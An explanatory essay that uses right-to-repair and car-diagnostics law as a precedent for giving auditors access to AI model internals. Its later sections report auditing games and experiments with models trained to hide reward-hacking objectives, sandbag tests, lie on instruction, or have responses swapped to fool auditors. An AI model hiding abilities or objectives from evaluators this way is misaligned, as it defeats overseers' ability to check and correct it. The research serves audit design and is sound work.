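# Right-to-repair law as a precedent for outside access to AI model internals

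## Repair access and AI access: what is being asked for

The right to repair is a legal claim of owners and independent repairers to the parts, tools, documents and data they need to fix a product. Carmakers, tractor makers and electronics firms have fought over it for about thirty years. According to the podcast 99% Invisible's *Enshittification*, the European Union passed a directive in 2024 that gave every member state until summer 2026 to have a repair law. Several US states also have repair laws. Auditors and researchers now want similar access to the inside of AI models, which most outsiders can test only by typing in a question and reading the answer. In both disputes a single vendor, the tractor's manufacturer or the model's developer, controls the product and decides who sees how it works.

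### How a machine stores its faults

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, each of which monitors a group of sensors and controls part of the vehicle. When a reading falls outside the manufacturer's programmed limits, the computer stores a diagnostic trouble code, which stands for a particular kind of fault, and often turns on a warning light. A mechanic plugs a scanner into a port in the cabin, reads the code and looks it up. Tractors work in much the same way, and phones keep similar records about their batteries and other parts.

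Reading the code is often not enough, because many repairs end with a command to the machine to clear the fault, calibrate the new sensor or accept the new part. According to Zero Waste Institute (2025), a technician who changes the oil in a Mercedes has to connect a scanner and use the carmaker's own software to reset the oil light. In Marketplace's *Right to repair is about more than DIY* (2021), Kyle Wiens, who runs the repair company iFixit, described farmers in California who can replace the transmission in a Ford pickup but not in a John Deere tractor. They can bolt the new one in, but it will not work without Deere's software. Electronics makers use a related technique called parts pairing, in which software prevents a replacement part from working fully until the manufacturer approves it.

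Four parties have an interest in repair access. The owner wants a working machine and some choice about who fixes it. The independent shop wants the dealer's tools at a price that leaves a profit, but sometimes they cost too much for that. The Drive's *Ford's CEO Doesn't Want You Fixing Your New Bronco* describes a shop that stopped paying for access to a German carmaker's system. It could still change the oil, but owners had to take certain other jobs to the dealership. The authorised dealer already has the tools, under a contract with the manufacturer, and does the work that others cannot. The manufacturer writes the software and decides who gets it.

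Campaigners say this arrangement is fairly new. Gordon-Byrne (2022), who directs the Repair Association, told the US Congress that manufacturers used to ship repair manuals and schematics with the product and offer software patches free on their websites. In a credo reproduced by the digital-rights group EFF, her association claims that owners have the right to "use it, modify it, and repair it". Modifying a product goes further than repairing it, and the difference matters a good deal when the product is an AI model.

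### What a language model consists of

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that runs them. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights on enormous amounts of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight. The dispute over access mostly concerns closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text to the model and receive text back through an API (application programming interface).

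The program cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers with its own weights, and the result goes to the next layer. These intermediate values, called activations, differ with every prompt and are lost once the answer is finished unless somebody records them.

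At the end of the stack, the model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

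An ordinary user sees the token a model produces but not its probability. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of opening its reply with a token that leads to a dangerous answer. An evaluator who asks a thousand times has roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing that reply at least once, whereas an evaluator who can read the token's probability needs only one query. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue for releasing log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) because evaluators can then estimate a model's performance directly instead of inferring it from samples.

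Three more records are not part of the answer a user sees: the raw chain of thought, usage logs and training logs. The raw chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they reply. It is ordinary text, but a vendor may show users only a summary of it, or nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that this reasoning can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer does not. Usage logs record what people asked, what the model answered and which tools it called. Training logs record what the developer did to produce the model and how much computing power it used.

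The last item is interpretability tools, which researchers use to try to read the activations. A probe is the simplest of them. The researcher collects activations from many prompts already known to fall into two groups, such as honest statements and lies, and trains a small classifier to tell the groups apart. The researcher then runs the classifier on activations from the model as it answers a new prompt, to see whether the pattern for lying appears.

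Trouble codes are only a partial analogy for activations. A carmaker's engineers wrote the list of codes, so the carmaker can hand over a table of their meanings. An AI developer has no such table for activations, so its staff have to work out by experiment what the numbers represent, and they have done so only in part. A developer that opened its model completely would be giving outsiders a large amount of raw data, along with any tools its staff had built to interpret it.

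### Levels of access

Evaluators use terms from software testing to describe how much of a model's internals they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopts three of them, black-box, grey-box and white-box, and adds outside-the-box access, which covers material around the model. In the entries below, gradients measure how much the output would shift if one of the numbers inside the model changed slightly, and fine-tuning a model means training it further on data of one's own choosing.

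| Level | What the outsider gets | One thing an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run a set of test questions and score the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Use the probabilities to guide a search for prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| White-box | The whole model: weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Fine-tune the model to bring out a harmful ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal |
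| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, logs, results of internal tests | Trace a fault to a data set or a decision made in training |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which in turn includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an evaluator could have plenty of it without seeing any activations. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access through an API, and that even this depended on the developer's discretion.

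Sources disagree about these labels more than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. They disagree even more about fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access, Charnock's group allows a basic form of it at the grey-box level, and Brundage's group lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, but none of the model's internals. A legal duty to provide "grey-box access" would therefore leave a vendor much of the choice about what to hand over, so anyone drafting such a duty would do better to name the items required.

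An outsider can also have full use of a model without possessing it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, under which an evaluator can run any procedure on the model indirectly, including gradients and fine-tuning, but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. This matters because vendors worry most about copying, and a copy of the weights is the product itself, whereas a list of trouble codes is not enough to build a tractor. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that weaker access also leaks some information, since an outsider may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone.

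### Auditor, researcher, user

People who call for "access to AI models" tend to run together three claimants who want different things.

An auditor checks a company against its own public claims, a law or an industry standard, so one of these has to exist before the audit. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards. They concede that where a company claims very little, verifying those claims has limited value. Much of what an auditor needs has little to do with activations, and their list of useful sources includes board minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff.

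A researcher investigates their own question and may never issue a verdict. Someone studying whether models carry an internal marker for dishonesty needs activations, freedom to publish, and access to the same version of the model for long enough that somebody else can repeat the experiment. They don't need board minutes. Auditors and researchers who do not work for the developer are both outside evaluators, and one organisation can do either job, which is partly why the two roles get confused.

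Users and deployers (businesses that build a vendor's model into their own services) want the system to work. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* explains that deployers typically hold the serving logs, the prompts in use and the record of tool calls, so they can see more than a regulator who arrives after an incident and can observe only the model's behaviour. They do not have the weights or the training data.

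Suppose an insurer's chatbot keeps inventing policy terms, and the insurer wants this fixed within days. An auditor would ask whether the developer had reported its error rate honestly, and a researcher might spend six months studying why the model invents things. Giving the auditor a secure room at the developer's offices would not directly help the insurer. Brundage and colleagues' scheme also excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models.

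Repair law developed in response to the kind of problem the insurer has. Its claimants are owners of broken machines and the repair shops they hire. The auditor is most like an emissions inspector, who tests cars but doesn't repair them. The researcher is perhaps most like a security specialist who takes apart a car's software to look for flaws.

### A right to repair for AI

The best-developed link between the two subjects so far centres on the user. Rumman Chowdhury's TED talk *Your right to repair AI systems* (2024) starts with farmers who fought for the right to repair their AI-powered tractors. Chowdhury, who co-founded Humane Intelligence and was running it at the time, proposes that everyone should be able to report and patch problems with AI systems, or even retrain the systems for their own purposes. She returned to the theme in *AI red teaming and right to repair* (2025), an episode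 of the business podcast AI at Scale, which connects it to red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. At around the same time, *The Symbiotic Right to Repair an Algorithm*, a panel session by Schlosser, Raskin and colleagues, started from a Californian repair law that came into force in July 2024 and asked why ordinary people might want to repair products that run on AI.

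The three actions Chowdhury names require different kinds of access. To report a problem, a user needs only the outputs and somebody at the vendor who is obliged to read the report. A patch can sit outside the model, as a changed instruction or an added filter. Retraining changes the weights, but the user doesn't need to see them. Some vendors already sell fine-tuning through an API, as Charnock and colleagues note of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. None of the three requires anyone to read an activation. A user who wanted a deeper diagnosis would probably hire a specialist, as a driver hires a mechanic, and the user's claim to access would start to resemble the outside evaluator's only at that point. Rumman Chowdhury's *Conversations That Move AI Forward* lists expert audits and wider access for "community-driven improvements" as separate lecture topics.

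The tractor analogy also has a weakness when applied to chatbots. The farmer physically has the tractor and its computers, and a software lock blocks access to those computers. The user of a closed-weight model has only an account, while the vendor keeps the weights. Changing those shared weights would change the product for every other customer, unless the vendor kept a separate version.

So the slogan does not fully apply to AI models, though parts of repair law might. A working right to repair needs an interface that outsiders can plug into, a rule that they get what the vendor's own dealers get, and a channel through which the data reaches them. It also needs limits on what the vendor may withhold, permission to bypass digital locks, a legal ground for the claim, and someone to enforce it. Legislatures and courts developed these elements for machines that people own and keep. The open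 question is which of them can be used to give outsiders access to the internals of a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

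## Car diagnostic codes: an interface fixed by law

Every new petrol car sold in the United States since the 1996 model year has a diagnostic port that any mechanic can use. Lawmakers required it mainly to reduce smog. A car that is very clean when it leaves the factory may pollute heavily a few years later because a part has failed, and the driver may not notice. Studies attribute about half of the emissions from late-model cars to malfunctions, according to the California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet*. The board, California's air-pollution regulator, wanted cars to detect such faults and report them to whoever repaired them.

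### From California to the Clean Air Act

California first required on-board diagnostics in the 1988 model year. Those systems monitored only a few components, and their warnings were not tied to a particular level of emissions. The California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostics II (OBD II) Regulatory Review* (1999) dates the adoption of a stricter second version, OBD II, to 14 September 1989. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in November 1990. Section 202(m) of the amended Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require diagnostic systems on new cars and light trucks from model year 1994, but allowed waivers for the first two years.

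Section 202(m) requires manufacturers to make diagnostics accessible as well as install them. The connector must be the same on every vehicle, access must not depend on a code or device that only the manufacturer supplies, and the output must be understandable without special decoding information. Without these requirements, a manufacturer could have fitted a plug of its own design, put a password on it, or sent out numbers that only its own software could interpret, and the diagnostics would have done little for anyone outside the dealerships.

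The section also requires manufacturers to promptly give anyone in the repair trade the information needed to use the diagnostic system and make emission-related repairs. Manufacturers may withhold trade secrets, but not if they already give the same information to their franchised dealers, directly or indirectly. This is an early equal-access rule, under which everyone else in the trade must get at least the information that dealers get.

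California's version became the national standard in practice because the EPA accepts it and nearly all manufacturers build to it. The requirements added little to the price of a new car, an average of $61 as the federal government estimated in 1996, because most of the work was writing software for a computer the car already had.

### One misfire, step by step

Suppose a worn spark plug in cylinder 1 of a four-cylinder engine sometimes fails to ignite the fuel, which mechanics call a misfire. The unburnt fuel passes into the exhaust, where it can overheat and ruin the catalytic converter. The California Air Resources Board's *Modifications to Malfunction and Diagnostic System Requirements*, the text of the OBD II regulation as amended in the late 1990s, sets out how the car must respond.

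The computer counts misfires and compares them with limits the manufacturer set by testing. One limit, measured over 200 turns of the engine, is the share of misfires that would damage the catalytic converter. Another, measured over 1,000 turns, is the share that would push emissions above one and a half times the legal standard. Each cylinder in this engine fires once every two turns, so 1,000 turns contain 2,000 firings. If the manufacturer had set the emissions limit at 2 per cent, the engine could misfire 40 times over those 1,000 turns without exceeding it.

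A single stretch of detected misfires might only mean a rough road, so the computer waits for confirmation. By the fourth time the misfires exceed the emissions limit in one trip, it must store a temporary code. If the same thing happens on the next trip, or on the next one at a similar speed, load and engine temperature, the computer stores a confirmed code and turns on the "Check Engine" light. It responds faster to the more dangerous kind of misfire, blinking the light once a second while the misfire is happening.

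The stored code is P0301. RecallCheck's *OBD-II Diagnostic Trouble Codes* explains each part: P stands for the powertrain (the engine and transmission), 0 for a generic code that means the same on all makes, 3 for ignition and misfire, and 01 for cylinder 1. A misfire in cylinder 2 gives P0302, and the series runs up to P0312 for cylinder 12, according to O'Reilly Auto Parts' customer guide *Check Engine Light DTC Code P0301 to P0312*. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the list of definitions in 1992 and still maintains it. The latest edition is *Diagnostic Trouble Code Definitions* (2025).

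Along with the code, the computer saves a "freeze frame", a snapshot of conditions when the fault occurred. It includes engine speed and load, coolant temperature and, where the car measures them, road speed and fuel pressure. The misfire's snapshot replaces any already stored for a less serious fault.

The mechanic finds the port from the driver's side, plugs in any scan tool built to the SAE standards, and reads the code, the snapshot and a set of live signals. These readings don't show why cylinder 1 is misfiring. The plug, the ignition coil or the fuel injector could be at fault, and a common test is to swap the coils of cylinders 1 and 2 and see whether the code changes from P0301 to P0302. The code narrows the search, and the regulation requires only that it identify the "likely area" of the malfunction.

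Clearing the memory turns off the light, so an owner facing an inspection might do that instead of paying for the repair. The computer therefore also reports which self-tests it has completed since the memory was last cleared. California's Smog Check inspectors fail a car with too many incomplete tests. For cars of model year 2000 and later, they rely mainly on the port and no longer measure the exhaust, so inspectors and repairers now depend on the same readout.

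The regulator requires proof that the manufacturer's diagnostic software works. Each year the manufacturer must set the components of a high-mileage test car to the point of failure, one at a time, and show that the warning light comes on. If the light stays off, the system fails the test. The regulator can also fit worn-out parts to a car and repeat the test itself.

### What the port left closed

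A dealer's scanner could do much more than the standard port guaranteed. The SAE list reserves ranges of codes for each manufacturer to define, and a generic tool could display one of these codes without explaining it. Dealers could also run two-way tests, in which the mechanic commands the car to do something, such as switch off one injector, and watches how the engine responds. And they could reprogram the car's computers, which many repairs require.

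California had pushed manufacturers towards secrecy about reprogramming because owners were fitting chips that gave more power, and the board did not want them to change the settings that limited emissions. The OBD II regulation required manufacturers to deter unauthorised reprogramming and, from model year 1999, to use encryption and write protection that needed a connection to the manufacturer's off-site computer. The regulation that made the car's computer readable therefore also helped to stop independent shops from reprogramming it, and it took a separate rule to restore their access.

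EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1995) was the agency's first rule on service information. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From Motor Vehicles and New Motor Vehicle Engines* (2003) went much further. The agency argued that clean air depended on independent garages. By industry estimates, they did up to 80 per cent of all repairs, and they did more of the work on older cars, which tend to pollute more. Many carmakers had told the agency that their dealers did not have enough service bays for all the cars on the road.

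Under the 2003 rule, each manufacturer must post its emission-related repair information on a website within six months of launching a model. After that, independent repairers must get updates at the same time as dealers, and the full text must stay online for 15 years. The manufacturer must explain its own trouble codes and license the information for two-way tests to toolmakers. It must also sell its dealers' scan tools at a fair and reasonable price. From model year 2004, it must support a common standard for reprogramming, so that a garage can use one device for several makes of car.

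The EPA set no maximum price for the websites. It required manufacturers to offer access to the whole site for one to three days, for 30 days and for a year. The shortest option mattered to a small garage that might see a particular make only twice a year. Before launch, manufacturers had to justify their prices to the agency and disclose what they charged their dealers. They also had to justify any later increase of 20 per cent or more above inflation.

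Carmakers' associations objected that the EPA had no authority to dictate the content of their service information, and that they had "huge motivation" to serve independent shops anyway. The EPA replied to concerns about cost that manufacturers had already developed the material for their dealers, so they would pay only to make it available and could recover that cost through their charges. This argument is strong wherever a dealer network exists, but it has little bearing on information that a vendor has never prepared for anyone outside the company.

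Because the rule was based on the Clean Air Act, it covered only emissions-related repairs. A garage could demand the procedure for an oxygen sensor but had no federal right to the one for an airbag. Manufacturers could remove functions unrelated to emissions from a dealer scan tool before selling it, provided the agency approved and they lowered the price.

### Massachusetts and the national memorandum

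Massachusetts went beyond emissions with the first state right-to-repair law for motor vehicles. Scherer (2024) traces the law's history in *Access to Motor Vehicle Software and Data*, a report for the US Congress. The legislature passed one version in July 2012. In November, 86 per cent of voters approved another in a ballot with 3.2 million participants. The two versions conflicted, and in 2013 the legislature replaced them with a single law.

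The 2013 law gives owners and independent shops the right to buy the same diagnostic and repair information as dealers, and tools with the same capabilities, on fair and reasonable terms. This right applies whether or not a fault affects emissions. The duty to sell dealer-grade tools covers vehicles from model year 2002 onwards. For model year 2018 onwards, manufacturers must also let a standardised tool that works across several makes connect to their diagnostic and repair systems. Without such a tool, an independent garage had to buy a separate scanner for every brand it serviced, so equal access to the dealer's tool was worth less to the garage than to the dealer.

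A shop that thinks a manufacturer has refused it something must first write to the manufacturer, which has 30 days to fix the problem. If the manufacturer doesn't, the shop can sue, and a breach counts as an unfair business practice under state law.

Carmakers did not want a different law in every state, so on 15 January 2014 their two main associations signed a memorandum with two trade groups for parts and repair businesses, promising to apply most of the Massachusetts terms across the country. The memorandum kept the 30-day period but sent unresolved complaints from independent shops to a panel drawn from the signatories. It left out vehicles over 14,000 pounds, which the Massachusetts law partly covers. The law and the memorandum both largely excluded telematics, the data a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer. Massachusetts held a vote on telematics in 2020.

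Most of the testimony on how well this worked comes from interested parties. The carmakers' alliance, opposing a copyright exemption in 2024, asserted that independent workshops already had all the diagnostic and repair tools they needed. In a letter to manufacturers, EPA (2026) praises their cooperation with the service industry and points to a joint task force that finds and corrects gaps in the available information. The Auto Care Association (2026), which represents the independent trade, wrote to the EPA in the same month that shops still needed equal access to the tools and information for all vehicle systems.

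Repair prices don't settle the matter. Scherer reports that maintenance and repair prices rose faster than consumer prices in general between 2000 and 2023, but names several possible causes, including more complicated cars and the pandemic. The repair trade's main complaint after 2014, which was about wireless data, is probably better evidence. Garages would be unlikely to have spent their money on that campaign if they still couldn't read ordinary codes through the port.

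Not even the broadest of these rules requires manufacturers to share their source code. According to the EPA letter, the federal duty to share service information does not cover proprietary designs or software code. Mechanics get the information dealers need to repair cars, which has never included source code.

### A standard readout for AI models

The diagnostic port works because regulators and engineers agreed in advance on how to connect, how to format the data and what each code means. For an AI model, connection and format would be fairly ordinary engineering problems. Agreeing on what the records mean is harder, and how much harder depends on the kind of record.

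The 2026 proposals for outside access by Charnock and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues define levels of access but not a standard interface. This is roughly like deciding that cars should store fault codes without specifying a connector or data format. An evaluator who moved from one developer to another could not use the same tool and expect the same data.

Logs are the easiest place to start because they record events, and people will disagree much less about whether the model called a tool than about whether an answer was harmful. A standard could specify the field names, the time stamp format and a minimum set of events to record.

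Two details of the car rules would carry over to AI almost unchanged. The first is the software identification number, which California began requiring the port to provide from model year 2000. A developer can update a model on its servers overnight, so an evaluator who tests it on Tuesday and again on Friday needs a similar number to know whether it is still the same model. The second is the freeze frame. When a model fails, the record could include its version, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, the settings in force and the tool calls up to that point. Unlike engine speed, though, a prompt may contain somebody's medical history, so an AI standard would need privacy rules that the car port did not need.

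Token probabilities are also good candidates for a standard because they have an exact mathematical definition, but models split text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats "misfire" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.02. Another splits it into "mis", with a probability of 0.1, and "fire", with a probability of 0.2 after "mis". Multiplying these gives 0.02, so both models assign the word the same probability even though none of their token probabilities match. A standard would therefore have to define comparisons over whole stretches of text.

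It would also have to specify where in the calculation the developer takes the reading. Many systems divide the raw scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 can turn probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent into about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so two developers could both report "the probability" honestly and mean different things. Once these details are specified, a token probability is, like coolant temperature, a well-defined reading that somebody still has to interpret.

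Incident records are harder because they need a threshold. California could define a reportable misfire because engineers could work back from an existing legal limit on emissions. There is no comparable number for, say, dangerous advice about chemistry. If each developer set its own threshold, two companies' counts for the same incident code might not be comparable. A standard could still require developers to publish their definitions. Similarly, California requires carmakers to submit a table listing every code, how it is detected and the threshold that triggers it.

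A standard for activations could fix the format and very little else. An evaluator could request the activations at layer 20 on the seventh token from any model and receive several thousand numbers in the same type of file. But the 500th number in one model's list has no particular relation to the 500th in another's, and even training the same design twice from different random starting points generally arranges the numbers differently. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that seem to correspond to a concept, and label them after studying examples. Different methods can divide the same activations into different features, so a standards body that assigned code numbers to features now would mostly be standardising guesses.

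The SAE's reserved ranges suggest a compromise in which a standard leaves space for readouts that each developer defines for itself, such as the output of its own probes. These readouts would not be treated as comparable across companies. The history of manufacturer-specific codes suggests that they would be of little use unless outsiders also received the explanations that the developer's staff use.

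A more ambitious standard would follow California's approach to faults. The board named the fault, largely let the manufacturer choose how to detect it, and required a test on a car with a known defect, rather than asking carmakers to publish raw sensor voltages for mechanics to interpret. An AI regulator could likewise name a fault, such as a model giving an answer that it internally represents as false, and test each developer's detector on models trained to have it. This test would be weaker than the one for cars. A worn spark plug causes the same kind of misfire in a test car as on the road, but a model trained to give false answers for a test may represent them quite differently from a model that developed the behavior by accident.

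## What model internals tell an auditor

A law that gives outsiders access to model internals has to specify which internals, and vendors will reasonably ask why auditors need each one. The EPA had an easier time with cars, because dealers already used the information and independent garages needed it for the same work. Nobody has a comparable list of the information an AI audit requires. Researchers have had to test how much an auditor gains from token probabilities, activations or fine-tuning, and the gain depends heavily on what the auditor wants to know.

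### The argument over black-box testing

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against auditing a model only by asking it questions and reading its answers. A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter. Such tests often miss backdoors, which are faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The auditor also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the two fail in different ways. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

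Casper's group concluded that every audit report should state what access the auditor had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as input and output testing, than direct access to its source code. The group called this claim unsubstantiated.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and that the question under audit should determine anything further. They see advantages in black-box tests because the evidence clearly comes from the system itself, the vendor reveals no proprietary code, and the same test works on models of different designs and is cheap enough to repeat.

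Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide when an auditor needs more evidence. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a hiring model accepts men and women at the same rate, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Suppose the auditor submits 400 comparable applications from each group, and the model accepts 50 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With only 100 applications from each group, it would arise about a quarter of the time. An auditor with the smaller sample needs more applications, and reading the model's activations would be a less direct way to get the same answer.

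Cen and Alur partly agree with Casper's group. They accept that auditors can't learn a developer's intentions or working practices from black-box tests, and that auditors will sometimes need token probabilities or other internal values. The two groups differ mainly in that Casper's treats deep access as a condition of a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur would have the auditor show that the question requires it. Neither paper reports an experiment that tested the same question with different levels of access.

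### Auditing games

Auditing games come closer to such an experiment. One team plants a fault in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means seeking high marks from the system that grades it instead of doing the task properly. They then trained the model to conceal this objective and had four teams look for it. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed.

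This result is often useful to people who argue for white-box access, but it doesn't establish that access to the weights made the difference. Weights and training data are different kinds of access, and a team with both might find the objective by searching the data alone. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of the teams' skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks. A blue team got progressively more access to the models and had to pick out those two. In 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all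 three honest models.

The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary incompetence. A probe for deception detected one of these models, but it also reacted to harmless quirks the red team had planted in others, such as using double negatives.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This resembles a mechanic's two-way test. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Changing the models was more useful in this game than reading their activations, although models deliberately trained to underperform may respond more readily to fine-tuning than models that underperform without being deliberately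 trained to.

Sheshadri's group replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to repeat the game thousands of times. The agent investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

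With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them used model internals. In each case, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for one of three techniques:

- text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text with no chat format around it;
- user sampling, which Marks's group introduced, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply;
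- prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the implanted behaviour from documents and been trained not to confess it by the milder of two methods. On models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with them. One group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, and in one version the agent detected it in only 1 run out of 16 when limited to a chat interface. It detected the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Prompting with prefilled replies worked about as well, at 15 runs.

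The investigating agent was part of the trouble. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features connected with competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better agent or a human specialist might have followed up on those features. The planted behaviours also all show up in what the models write, so a good enough set of prompts can expose them. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on faults that do not show up in the text.

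A law could require vendors to give evaluators control over the exact text that the model receives. All three successful techniques depend on this control, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. Providing it would be inexpensive and wouldn't require vendors to reveal any weights or activations.

### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues point out that arguments about access usually ignore an auditor's need for data and computing power. An auditor without access to activations might manage with more queries, which would give vendors and auditors something to negotiate over. In their experiment, Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power and measured how well the audit worked at each combination.

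The researchers used a small neural network as a stand-in for the auditor. For each combination of access, computing power and data, they trained the network on what the auditor would be allowed to see, such as answers alone or answers with activations, and then tested it on new cases. They measured computing power by the network's size and data by the number of queries.

They then drew level curves, each joining combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If a curve slopes, the auditor can make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, extra access makes no difference.

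Access to model internals made very little difference in a fairness audit. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which answer yes or no, and had an auditing network estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups of people. The gap can run from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large auditing network, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so they already contain what the auditor needs.

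A developer can cheat in an audit by returning the model's response to a different question from the one the auditor sent. For example, if the auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject, the developer can send back the response to a similar application that it would accept. A bare "yes" is a plausible answer to either application. Across 1,500 small classifiers, auditors who saw only the answer did no better than chance at detecting the swap, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had.

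The researchers scored this task by AUROC, the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On average across the budgets for data and computing power, the model's raw score for its answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still contains some information about the question the model really received, which later layers have lost.

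How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers chose each substitute question so that the model was about equally confident in both answers. In an earlier version, they used the most similar question with the opposite answer, and anyone who could see the raw score could detect the switch from the model's unusually low confidence. A more determined developer might fake the activations too. Goyal's group argues that faking many consistent layers is harder than changing one answer, but the developer in the experiment did not try to fake them.

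### Trading queries for access

The lie-detection task used Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Each model answered simple questions, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive. When told to lie, Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional dish. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model normally answered the question correctly. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

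The scores below are AUROCs, averaged over the four models, for the largest auditing network.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of white-box access came from a single layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the auditing network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

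An auditor with 100 transcripts from the Mistral model and access to that one layer gets a score of 0.849. If the vendor withdraws the layer and offers token probabilities and more queries instead, the score falls to 0.778 with 300 transcripts but reaches 0.856 with 1,000. On this model, token probabilities and 900 extra transcripts therefore make up for about as much as the auditor loses without the layer.

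The number of transcripts needed to replace the layer is very different for other models. On Gemma, the auditor needs 3,000 transcripts to make up for the lost layer, with scores of 0.932 and 0.930. On Llama, even 3,000 transcripts without the layer score only 0.915, against 0.936 for 100 transcripts with it. On Qwen, the same comparison is 0.884 against 0.983. If a regulator used the Mistral results to decide how many transcripts should replace the layer on Qwen, the auditor would be much worse off.

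Even favourable trades require the auditor to know which transcripts contain lies, and labelling 3,000 transcripts takes far more work than sending 3,000 queries. But the larger sets mostly repeated the same few hundred statements. More varied data might have raised the score, so the experiment may understate what an auditor can do with queries.

### Lies of a different kind

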